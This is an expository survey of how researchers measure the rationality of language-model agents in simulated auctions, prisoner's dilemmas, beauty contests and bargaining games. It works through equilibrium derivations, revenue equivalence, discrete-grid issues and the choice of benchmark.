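# Measuring the rationality of language-model agents in auctions and other strategic games

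## Auctions, equilibrium and what a simulated evaluation contains

A language-model agent is a language model that receives the rules of a game and a description of its own situation, then outputs text that a program converts into a move. Researchers place such agents in simulated auctions, markets and negotiations to test whether they play rationally. In economics, a rational player picks the move with the highest expected payoff, given what it knows and what it expects the other players to do.

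Some economists who run these simulations want cheap substitutes for human subjects. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models for under 400 dollars, roughly a thousandth of what modern auction experiments with people cost. Other researchers expect AI agents to become bidders themselves. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, analyse markets where agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent in these markets values a prompt at the reward it expects for its response, minus the cost of producing it.

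Auctions are well suited to measuring rationality because auction theory is old and exact, and because the researcher can set each bidder's value, which is the most the bidder could pay for the item without losing money. In a real sale, an outsider rarely knows this value and so cannot tell whether a bid of 40 was shrewd or foolish. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020) gives the experimenter's control over values as the reason experiments can test the theory's predictions precisely, and the same holds when the subjects are language models.

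### One simulated round

The appendix to the paper by Shah and colleagues describes a single round from start to finish. The models are now several years old, but the procedure still illustrates what an evaluation contains.

The three bidders, Andy, Betty and Charles, are each a separate call to the model. Andy's prompt explains the rules. Every bidder has a value between 0 and 99 dollars, with all values equally likely. Everyone bids privately and at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The prompt also instructs Andy to put long-run profit first and to explore different strategies, including risky ones. Andy first writes a short plan to start at half of its value and vary from there. The program then draws Andy's value, 73, and asks for a bid as only a single number, and Andy answers 36.5.

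Ordinary code then compares the three bids, names the highest bidder the winner (at random if there is a tie), works out the price, and credits the winner with its value minus that price. The winning bid was 57, so Andy earned nothing. The program reports the result, Andy writes a reflection on what a higher or lower bid would have done, and the next round begins with new values. Fifteen such rounds, with the same agents and a shared history, make up one session.

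Andy's bid of 36.5 broke the rule that bids be in whole dollars. It lost to 57, but so would the equilibrium bid for a value of 73, which is about 49, as derived below. The prompt also encouraged exploration, so the low opening bid may reflect the instructions more than any misunderstanding of the auction.

### The auction formats

Four formats come up again and again in this literature.

- In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.
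- In a second-price sealed-bid auction the highest bidder also wins, but pays the second-highest bid. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction.
- In an ascending-clock auction the price rises in steps and bidders drop out for good. The last one left wins, at the price where the last rival quit.
- In an all-pay auction every bidder pays its own bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. Lobbying contests work roughly like this.

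In a descending auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Klemperer (2004) explains in *A Survey of Auction Theory* that a bidder only has to choose the price at which to call out, which in theory is the same problem as choosing a bid in a first-price auction.

In an evaluation, the sealed formats yield one number per bidder. In the clock auctions of Shah and colleagues, the price instead rose one dollar at a time, and at every step the program prompted each remaining bidder to choose whether to stay. A loser's exit price can be read like a bid. The winner never exits, so the data give only a lower bound on the price at which it would have left.

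### Private and common values

With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and learning what others think would not change that figure. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. With pure common values, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The standard example is an oil lease, where each company has its own geological estimate of the same oil. Many real sales mix the two. The buyer of a painting, for example, cares about both the picture and its resale price.

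Auctions for items with a common value are subject to the winner's curse. Suppose a lease is worth 50 to whoever gets it, and three companies make estimates that are off by up to 20 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Each company's estimate averages 50, but the highest of the three averages 60. If all three bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner therefore overpays by 10 on average. A rational bidder allows for this before bidding by considering what the lease is likely to be worth if every rival's estimate was lower.

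Private values need not be independent. In one set-up of Shah and colleagues, each bidder's value is the sum of a number shared by all bidders and a number of its own, each between 0 and 20. The bidder learns this sum and, if it wins, earns the sum minus the price. Its value is therefore private, but a high value suggests that the other bidders' values are probably high too. Some results below require private values to be independent, and others do not.

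### The second-price auction has a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. In a second-price auction with private values, bidding your value is a dominant strategy. William Vickrey established this in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the paper that founded auction theory.

The proof goes by cases. For a bidder with a value of 70, it compares an honest bid with bids of 60 and 80. Only the highest rival bid matters, because that is the price the bidder pays if they win.

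| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding 60 | Profit from bidding 70 | Profit from bidding 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 65 | 0 (loses) | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | −5 |
| 90 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |

In a second-price auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price the winner pays. If a bidder values the item at 70, bidding 60 instead changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and the bidder then misses a profit. With a bid of 80, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and the bidder wins at a loss. The same reasoning applies to any other value and bid. No other bid does better than bidding one's value, but many do equally well, so Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, calls the strategy weakly dominant.

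The argument holds regardless of how many rivals there are, how their values arise, whether they are sensible, or how the bidder feels about risk. The second-price auction is therefore an unusually clean test, because an agent with a private value cannot use its beliefs about the others to justify bidding above or below that value. The clock auction has the same solution, which is to stay in until the price reaches your value. Although the solution is the same, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites laboratory work from 1987 in which subjects found the dominant strategy more easily with an ascending price than with sealed bids.

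### The first-price equilibrium

A bidder in a first-price auction that bids its full value earns nothing even when it wins. To profit, it has to shade its bid, meaning bid below its value. Shading more raises the profit from a win but lowers the chance of winning. The best amount to shade depends on how the others bid, so no strategy is dominant and theorists have to solve for an equilibrium.

A strategy here is a rule that assigns a bid to every value the bidder might have. A set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each strategy maximises the bidder's expected payoff, given the other bidders' strategies and the probabilities of their values.

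Let there be $n$ bidders, with values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100. Assume they are risk-neutral, which means they care only about average profit and would be indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 20. Suppose each rival bids some fraction $a$ of its value. A bid of $b$ beats one rival if that rival's value is below $b/a$, which has probability $b/(100a)$. It beats all $n-1$ rivals with that probability raised to the power $n-1$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore expects a profit of

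$$(v-b)\left(\frac{b}{100a}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $(n-1)(v-b)=b$, and so

$$b=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v.$$

The fraction $a$ cancels out. If the rivals bid $(n-1)/n$ of their values, the best reply is to bid the same fraction, so it is an equilibrium for every bidder to do so. Each bids half its value when there are two bidders, two thirds when there are three, and nine tenths when there are ten.

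This derivation assumed that rivals bid in proportion to their values. Klemperer assumes only that bids rise with values, derives a differential equation, and gets the same answer for the uniform case. Trivedi and colleagues, citing Chawla and Hartline, add that the first-price equilibrium is unique when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. An evaluator therefore does not have to choose among equilibria before scoring a bid.

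The benchmark still depends on how the rivals bid, whereas bidding one's value in a second-price auction is optimal however they bid. For example, a bidder with value 90 might face two rivals who bid half their values, and so never more than 50. A bid of 50 is then certain to win (ties aside) and earns 40. The equilibrium bid of 60 also wins every time but earns only 30. An agent that had worked out how its rivals were bidding would correctly depart from equilibrium.

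### Three bidders, and revenue equivalence

With three bidders, the three randomly drawn values split the range from 0 to 100 into four gaps that are equal on average, so the expected values are 75 for the highest, 50 for the middle and 25 for the lowest. In a second-price auction where everyone bids their value, the price is the middle value, so expected revenue is 50. In a first-price auction, the winner pays two thirds of the highest value, so expected revenue is two thirds of 75, which is also 50.

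If a bidder with value $v$ has the highest value, the other two values lie between 0 and $v$, and the larger of them averages $\tfrac{2}{3}v$. The bidder would therefore expect to pay $\tfrac{2}{3}v$ in the second-price auction, which is exactly what it bids in the first-price auction.

The general result is the revenue equivalence theorem. Vickrey proved it for uniform values and then for a wider class of distributions. Myerson extended it around 1981, as did Riley and Samuelson separately. Klemperer's version for private values assumes that a fixed number of risk-neutral bidders draw their values independently from the same continuous distribution. Any two auction formats then yield the same expected revenue if, in equilibrium, the item always goes to the bidder with the highest value and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no profit.

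The proof uses the fact that a bidder whose value is slightly higher than $v$ could copy a bidder with value $v$. It would win as often and pay as much, and would gain the small difference in value each time it won. So expected profit must rise with value at a rate equal to the probability of winning. If the bidder with the highest value always wins, that probability is the same in every format, here $(v/100)^2$, so expected profits and expected payments are also the same.

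With three bidders, for example, a bidder with value 60 wins with probability 0.36. In the first-price auction it pays 40 when it wins, so its expected payment is 14.4. In the second-price auction the price varies but averages 40 when this bidder wins, so the expected payment is again 14.4. In the all-pay auction the equilibrium bid is $\tfrac{2}{3}v^3/100^2$, so this bidder pays 14.4 whether it wins or loses.

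In equilibrium, first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue on average, but a first-price sale never brings in more than 66.7, while a second-price sale can bring in nearly 100 or nearly nothing.

Each condition matters. Risk-averse bidders shade their bids less in a first-price auction, because a higher bid works like insurance against losing, but they bid the same in a second-price auction, so the first-price seller earns more. Vickrey found that either format may earn more if bidders draw their values from different distributions. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) let a bidder's payoff depend on its own preferences, other people's preferences and the item's quality. In their model, ascending auctions bring higher average prices than second-price auctions, which bring higher average prices than first-price auctions if bidders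 are risk-neutral.

The equilibrium formulas also assume that values and bids are continuous, while simulations usually use whole numbers. Shah and colleagues defend the continuous formulas as a customary approximation, but they also report work by Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon showing that the familiar symmetric equilibrium often does not exist on a discrete grid, and that for the all-pay auction it does not exist however fine the grid is.

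The revenue equivalence theorem describes equilibrium play. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites laboratory tests from 1980 and 1982 in which human bidders did not produce equal revenues. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) found that second-price auctions were better for the seller with some learning algorithms, while first-price auctions were better with programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Unequal revenues in a simulation thus show that some condition of the theorem failed, but not which one.

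### Revenue, surplus, welfare and efficiency

Revenue is what the seller receives. A winning bidder's surplus is its value for the item minus the price. A losing bidder's surplus is zero, except in the all-pay format, where it is minus the amount the bidder pays. Welfare is the total gain of the seller and bidders. Payments cancel in this total because they go from bidders to the seller, so if a single item is sold and is worth nothing to the seller, welfare equals the winner's value.

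Suppose the three values turn out to be 84, 63 and 30, and everyone plays the equilibrium.

| | First-price | Second-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56 | 63 | 58 |
| Bidder surplus | 28 | 21 | 26 |
| Welfare | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The format changes how the seller and bidders split the 84. Averaged over many draws, though, the formats give the same split. Average welfare is 75, of which the seller gets 50 and the three bidders together get 25.

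Efficiency is welfare as a share of the highest welfare possible. It is 100% in every column of the table because the bidder with the highest value wins each time. If that bidder shaded too much in the first-price auction and bid 40 instead of 56, the bidder with value 63 would win with its equilibrium bid of 42. Revenue would then be 42, bidder surplus 21, welfare 63, and efficiency 63/84, or 75%.

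### Three families of measure

An evaluation can score such play by its distance from a benchmark, by what the distance cost, or by what happened in the market.

An evaluator measures distance by comparing each move with a benchmark strategy. If the benchmark is the first-price equilibrium, a bidder with value 90 should bid 60. A bid of 50 then has a signed deviation of −10 and a bid of 70 has one of +10, but both have an absolute deviation of 10. Most experiments with language-model bidders report a measure of this kind.

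Some measures calculate how much expected payoff a move gives up. Against two equilibrium rivals, the bid of 60 wins with probability 0.81 and earns 24.3 on average. The bid of 50 wins with probability 0.5625 and earns 22.5 on average, a loss of 1.8. The bid of 70 always wins, since no rival bids above 66.7, and earns 20, a loss of 4.3. The bid of 70 therefore loses more than twice as much as the bid of 50, although both are 10 away from the benchmark. Regret and exploitability also measure lost payoff. Regret compares a whole series of rounds with the best fixed alternative, and exploitability measures how much players could gain by switching to best replies.

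Market outcomes are revenue, surplus, welfare and efficiency. They are easy to compute and matter most to whoever runs the market, but they can obscure what individual agents do. If all three bidders in a first-price auction bid half their values, the bidder with the highest value still wins and efficiency stays at 100%, even though the seller's expected revenue falls from 50 to 37.5.

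## Choosing the game and the standard of rational play

Before scoring a bid, an evaluator has to decide what a rational bid would have been. Researchers use "rational" in at least five senses, and a bid can be rational in one sense and a mistake in another.

| Sense of "rational" | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Playing the equilibrium | Does the agent bid as theory predicts for players who are all rational and expect the same of each other? |
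| Replying best to the opponents it faces | Could the agent have earned more against these particular opponents? |
| Choosing consistently | Do the agent's choices fit together, and fit its stated beliefs, as if it had one goal? |
| Resembling human subjects | Would people have done the same? |
| Winning | Does the agent earn more than the other players? |

Consistency is the weakest standard of rational play. An agent that expects low bids from its rivals and bids high anyway is inconsistent, even if the high bid happens to be profitable. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for such inconsistencies between what a model observes, believes and does. But an agent can act consistently on foolish beliefs, so passing such a test does not show that it bids well.

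Researchers who want models to stand in for human subjects care about how closely the models' play resembles people's. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for example, puts six models through rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments designed for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applies a stricter test, fixing in advance how close a model's average had to be to the human figure. In a game where four players contribute to a common pool, eight of eleven models matched people in the first round, and none did in the last.

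Resemblance to human play can conflict with the other standards. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment with second-price auctions in which 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value. In their own simulations, 66% of the models' bids were below it. Both are mistakes, so a model that imitated people perfectly would often overbid.

### Games with a dominant strategy

In a second-price auction with private values, most of these conflicts disappear, because bidding one's value is both the equilibrium and a best reply to any rivals. An evaluator needs to know only the agent's value to score its bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) therefore measures error as the simple distance between bid and value.

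This benchmark also holds when bids must be in whole dollars. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020), in *The importance of being discrete*, prove that if ties are settled by a random draw, bidding one's value remains the only equilibrium without dominated bids. If tied bidders win nothing, bidding one dollar above one's value does just as well as bidding one's value.

The test is narrow, however, because an agent can pass it without thinking about its rivals at all. It also separates stronger models poorly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, reports that the stronger ones already bid close to their values. And bidding one's value is a dominant strategy only in a single auction. Bidders who meet repeatedly could take turns winning at low prices, and an agent that always bid its value might disrupt this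 arrangement and earn less as a result.

### Equilibrium or best reply

In a first-price auction, as noted earlier, equilibrium play and the best reply can differ. Take three bidders with values from 0 to 100, and suppose that two of them bid only a third of their values, so neither ever bids more than 33.3. The other bidder has a value of 60. A bid of $b$, up to 33.3, beats both rivals with probability $(3b/100)^2$, so it earns on average

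$$(60-b)\left(\frac{3b}{100}\right)^2.$$

This formula would keep rising until $b=40$, but a bid of about 33.3 already wins every time, and bidding more only raises the price. So the best bid is about 33.3, which earns 26.7. The equilibrium bid of 40 also wins every time but earns only 20. An evaluator who measures distance from equilibrium would record an error of 6.7 for the better bid and no error for the worse one.

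The disagreement occurs only at high values. When the value is 50 or less, two thirds of it is at most 33.3, and the equilibrium bid is still the best reply.

The best reply is a fair standard only if the agent could have known how its rivals bid. In a single round against strangers, 40 is a sensible bid, and an agent that bids 33.3 may have been lucky. After a dozen rounds in which no rival has bid above 33, a bid of 40 is harder to defend. An evaluator can also tell the agent what to expect. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), agents receive a forecast of the competing bids, so every task has an exact right answer and nobody has to solve for an equilibrium. This design tests calculation but not judgement about opponents.

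Equilibrium play is easier to justify as the standard of rationality in two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker. A player who follows the equilibrium cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is, provided the players alternate seats. However, *Poker Arena* (2026) points out that such a player earns less than it could against weak opponents. A first-price auction is not zero-sum and offers no similar guarantee. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which covers the bluffing game Liar's Poker, adds that an equilibrium strategy may not win in a game with several players, because the others may not be playing their equilibrium strategies.

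An agent can also win without approximating equilibrium play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) concludes that models of the GPT-4o generation could not approximate equilibrium poker. But GPT-4o still won chips from two of three programs that did not play the equilibrium either.

Beauty contests show that a player who follows the equilibrium strategy can lose when others don't. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. *Economics Arena for Large Language Models* (Guo, Bu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five players and numbers from 0 to 10. If four players pick 10 and one picks 0, the average is 8 and the target is 5.3, which is nearer to 10 than to 0. The player who picked 0 loses but would have won with 6.

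EconArena was one of the first test suites for language models in economic games. When nine models played beauty contests against each other, GPT-3.5 earned the most. This could have been because it was more rational or because it was better at guessing how irrational the others would be. To find out which, the researchers had each model play four hard-coded rational opponents and told it that they were rational, so that equilibrium play was also the best reply. Claude 2 and GPT-4 came closest to equilibrium play, with GPT-3.5 slightly behind. The design is still good, though the models are long obsolete.

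### Winning and playing well

An agent can also earn more than its opponent by playing badly. *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, AAMAS 2025) studies a first-price auction with two bidders and values from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If one bidder does so but the other, being risk-averse, bids 60% of its value, the paper's formulas give average earnings of 15.4 for the overbidder and 13.9 for the equilibrium bidder. If both had bid half, each would have earned 16.7 on average.

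Overbidding has lowered the overbidder's profit, but it has lowered its rival's by more, so the overbidder ranks first on profit even though it is the only one making a mistake. When a rival bids a fixed share of its value, a bidder's best reply is to bid half its own value, but never more than the rival's highest possible bid. The equilibrium bidder could not have done better, then, even if it had known about the overbidding. The overbidder comes out ahead of its rival whenever it bids more than 50% but less than about 73% of its value.

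It also occurs when both bidders know that their risk attitudes differ and adjust their bids accordingly. This equilibrium had no known formula, so the researchers computed it numerically. At one level of risk aversion, the risk-averse bidder earned 16.0 and the risk-neutral bidder earned 15.4, whereas each would have earned 16.6 if both had been risk-neutral.

Many test suites rank agents by results, often because the game is too complicated to solve. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, AucArena. Three bidders with fixed budgets compete for ten items, sold one at a time in ascending auctions. Each item is worth the same to everyone, but the bidders see only an estimate that is 10% too high. The researchers converted profits into a skill rating of the kind used in online games. A simple program that always raised by the minimum,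 up to a fixed limit for each item, outranked most of the language models in most settings.

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer game that mixes auctions, bluffing and bargaining. Over 242 games, two hand-written programs beat most of the seven inexpensive models tested. If a simple program beats a model, better play was evidently possible, even if nobody has solved the game. But a ranking does not measure how much more the top agent could have earned, and it may change when different agents enter.

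### Solving the game that the program runs

The standard equilibrium may not exist when values and bids must be whole numbers. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon show this for a first-price auction with three bidders in which tied bidders win nothing. They look for a symmetric pure equilibrium, in which all bidders follow the same rule and the rule assigns a single bid to each value. The $S$ possible values, $0, 1, \dots, S-1$, are equally likely. In any such equilibrium, a bidder with value 2 bids 1 and a bidder with value 3 bids 2. Bids cannot fall as values rise, and they cannot jump by two, so a bidder with value 4 must bid either 2 or 3.

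- If the rule is to bid 2, this bidder wins when both rivals have values of 2 or less, and expects $2\times(3/S)^2=18/S^2$. Bidding 3 instead would beat all rivals with values up to 4, and so earn at least $(5/S)^2=25/S^2$.
- If the rule is to bid 3, the bidder wins when both rivals have values of 3 or less, and expects $(4/S)^2=16/S^2$. Bidding 2 instead would earn $18/S^2$.

Either way the bidder gains by breaking the rule, so no such equilibrium exists. Three different rules can still form an equilibrium, and Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon found one in which every bidder bids within about a dollar of two thirds of its value. All-pay auctions have no symmetric pure equilibrium on a grid, at least with eleven or more possible values. An equilibrium in which players randomise always exists, but the benchmark is then a set of probabilities over bids, so distance from the equilibrium bid has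 no clear meaning.

Rounding equilibrium bids to whole dollars can make very little difference in a first-price auction. In the auction that Shah and colleagues ran, where chance settles ties, suppose a bidder's two rivals each bid two thirds of their value, rounded to the nearest dollar. Calculating the expected profit from every possible bid shows that following the same rule is almost always a best reply. The only exception is a bidder with a value of $1, who would gain less than a hundredth of a cent by bidding $0 instead of $1. The rounded formula is therefore not an exact equilibrium, but it is close enough to use for scoring bids.

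An evaluator can run the same check on any auction of this size. The program fixes the rivals to the textbook strategy, tries every permitted bid for every value, and reports the largest gain from deviating. If that gain is large, the evaluator needs a new benchmark, which may be hard to find. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when bidders may hold different beliefs about each other, so no known method is fast in every case. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is also hard when bidders share the same beliefs but their values are correlated.

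Choosing a grid that preserves the textbook solution is easier. For three bidders, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon recommend values in multiples of 3, bids in multiples of 2, and no prize for tied bidders. Bidding exactly two thirds of one's value is then an equilibrium. Adding even one bid between the multiples of 2 would break it. For example, if 39 were allowed, a bidder with value 60 could bid 39 instead of 40 and win just as often. Another option is to keep whole-dollar bids but draw values from a continuous range, which guarantees that some pure equilibrium exists.

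Limits on bids can also prevent agents from playing the equilibrium strategy. Shah and colleagues ran a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders, the risk-neutral equilibrium is to bid twice one's value. But their prompt capped bids at 99, the highest possible value. Bidders with values of 50 or more could not bid twice their value, so their bids below the equilibrium are not evidence of caution.

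Budgets change the solution when they must cover several auctions. Suppose a bidder has 100 to spend on two items, each worth 90 to it, in successive second-price auctions. If it bids its value and wins the first item for 80, it earns 10 but has only 20 left, so it cannot buy the second item for 30, which would have earned it 60.

The evaluator also has to consider whether the players know which round is the last. Affonso's models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and knew its length. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other nothing. In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. Players who expect defection in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, or in the eighth, and so on back to the first. The equilibrium is therefore to defect in every round.

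Yet one of Affonso's scripted opponents played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Against it, defecting in every round earns 14 points in total, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed roughly this pattern across its opponents, cooperating more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people. These percentages are rough because the models played each scripted opponent only once per game. The last round is still the least ambiguous to score, because the best move there does not depend on the opponent.

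If nobody knows when a game will end, many more outcomes can be equilibria, including ones in which all bidders bid low. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels model firms that meet in many first-price auctions and choose how aggressively their software bids. In equilibrium, both firms choose software that bids below the one-auction benchmark, and each earns up to 18.5 per auction instead of 16.7. Low bids in a long session may therefore be a sensible response to repetition. An evaluator using the one-auction benchmark should change opponents every round, or at least announce the last round.

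### Risk attitude and the agent's objective

The first-price benchmark assumes that a bidder cares only about average profit. Economists often model risk aversion by raising each profit to a power $\eta$ below 1 before taking the average, so that doubling a profit makes it less than twice as valuable. For three bidders with the same $\eta$, the derivation in the previous section then gives

$$b=\frac{2}{2+\eta}\,v.$$

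With $\eta=1$, a bidder bids the familiar two thirds of their value. With $\eta=0.5$, the fraction is four fifths, so a bidder with value 60 bids 48 instead of 40. A researcher who can choose $\eta$ freely can justify any bid between two thirds of a bidder's value and the full value. The researcher therefore cannot tell from high bids alone whether a bidder in a first-price auction is making a mistake or is averse to risk.

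Shah and colleagues found bids above the risk-neutral benchmark and offered risk aversion as one possible explanation, but they controlled for it in only one intervention. Risk attitude should not affect bids in second-price auctions, yet their models underbid in about two thirds of cases in that format, which risk aversion cannot explain. The researchers suggest loss aversion. But a bid equal to one's value can never lose money in a second-price auction, so loss aversion should not make a bidder who understands the rules bid less.

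In laboratory experiments, subjects care about points because they can exchange them for money. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) omits this exchange on the grounds that models need no incentive to play. The prompt then has to supply the objective. Shah and colleagues report that reminding agents to maximise profit brought their bids closer to the theoretical prediction. A fuller prompt would also tell the agent to be risk-neutral, to ignore other players' profits, and whether to maximise profit over one round or the whole session.

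Small changes in the objective can move the benchmark a long way. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, study agents that maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. With three bidders in a first-price auction, the expected return is proportional to

$$\frac{v-b}{b}\,b^2=(v-b)\,b,$$

which is highest at half the bidder's value. An agent with value 60 then bids 30. This bid looks 10 too low against the profit benchmark but is exactly right for the agent's goal. Revenue equivalence also fails, because these agents still bid their full values in a second-price auction.

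Giving an agent explicit instructions tests whether it can pursue a stated goal, but someone who plans to deploy it with a vaguer prompt needs to know what it does by default. Without a stated goal, though, deviations from rational play are hard to interpret. Affonso acknowledges that the models that cooperated in the last round may have valued cooperation for its own sake or may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

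### Games the model may know by heart

Solutions to textbook games appear many times in language models' training text, so a model that bids two thirds of its value may have worked out a best response or remembered a formula.

One remedy is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* never names the game and calls the two choices blue and yellow, while Affonso uses random pairs of letters. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguises the beauty contest by rewording it. But a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs.

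Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so accepting any positive offer earns more, although people often reject low ones. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. The right policy is then to reject any offer below 40. Twelve models each faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, with every offer repeated twenty times.

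The one model trained for reasoning was the only one to set the right threshold. Qwen3-32B set its threshold at 30, close to where people set theirs in the ordinary game, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when it could have had 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even those of 10. All twelve were open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

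Auctions are easy to alter in the same way. If three bidders draw values from 40 to 100 instead of from 0 to 100, the first-price equilibrium bid is $40+\tfrac{2}{3}(v-40)$. A bidder with value 70 should then bid 60, whereas the memorised formula, $\tfrac{2}{3}v$, gives 46.7. In a second-price auction, the evaluator could charge the winner an extra fee of 10. The dominant strategy is then to bid 10 less than one's value, so an agent that has memorised the usual advice to bid its value will bid 10 too much. The benchmark still does not depend on how rivals bid.

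### How sharp a benchmark each game offers

| Game | Benchmark for a single move | What the benchmark depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price or clock auction, private values | One exact bid or exit price for each value | The player's own value |
| First-price auction | One bid for each value | Rivals' bids and values, risk attitude |
| All-pay auction | One bid for each value in theory, often a random choice on a grid | The same, and the grid |
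| Beauty contest with three or more players | 0 in equilibrium | The other players' guesses |
| Pricing game | The one-round equilibrium price | Demand, costs, and whether play repeats |
| Bargaining with private information | Refuse any deal that loses money | The player's own value or cost |
| Double auction | No simple formula in general | Other traders' offers, and the trading rules |

Beauty contests are useful for studying how many steps ahead a player reasons, but they are weaker tests of whether a player has made an error. People usually guess far above 0, so a high guess may be the best reply to them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) stresses that the number of players is crucial. No strategy is dominant with three or more players, but 0 is dominant with two because the lower guess always wins. The two-player game therefore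 gives as clear a benchmark as a second-price auction.

In a pricing game, firms set prices and customers choose which firm to buy from. An evaluator who knows demand and costs can calculate the equilibrium for a single round. But in repeated play, firms may sustain higher prices by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner describe earlier work in which simple learning algorithms reached such prices without being instructed to collude. A price above the one-round equilibrium may be a good reply to the other firms even if it is bad for customers.

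In bargaining, neither side should accept a deal that loses money, but many divisions of the gains can be equilibria, so there is no single correct split to measure against. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore reports loss-making deals, each side's share of the gains, and how often the parties reach a deal. When a profitable deal was possible, the five models it tested accepted a loss less than 1% of the time. When no profitable deal was possible, sellers were more prone to accept a loss, and OpenAI's o3 model, acting as buyer, got sellers to do so in 5% of cases.

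In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers. The point where supply meets demand gives a clear prediction for the market price, but it does not determine what each trader should offer before the market settles. A market can settle near the predicted price even if some traders bid poorly, so that price is a better benchmark for the market than for individual agents.

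## Setting up the agent: instructions, bidding format, memory and opponents

An agent's bids depend partly on how the researcher presents the game. In one second-price auction, OpenAI's GPT-4o submitted sealed bids that averaged $3.30 below its value. When the auction used a rising price instead, GPT-4o dropped out at an average of only $0.50 below its value. Google's Gemma 3 ranked last of four models with sealed bids and second with the rising price. A score therefore applies only to the set-up in which the model was tested.

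### Sealed bids and rising prices

*Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026), by Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes, tested the same models on the same decision presented in many forms. Each of three bidders had a private value drawn from the whole-dollar amounts between $0 and $49, all equally likely. The sealed version was an ordinary second-price auction. In the clock version, the price rose 50 cents at a time, and the program did not announce who had dropped out. Both versions have the same dominant strategy, so the benchmark in each is the bidder's value.

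The four main models are old. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B from 2025. The researchers chose models that still made enough mistakes for the effect of a change in set-up to be visible.

| Model | Average deviation, sealed bid (dollars) | Average deviation, clock (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
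| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

These are signed averages, in which overbids and underbids can cancel.

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a reason why people find the clock auction easier. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 sees a price of 35. Leaving now earns nothing. Planning to stay until 60 also earns nothing at worst, so the bidder can see that staying is safe without thinking about the rivals. The comparison is harder with sealed bids, because a bid of 60 may earn nothing, while a bid of 50 may earn a profit of 60 if both rivals bid zero. To see that 60 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. Li calls a format "obviously strategy-proof" if bidders can see that its dominant strategy is best without working through what their rivals might do.

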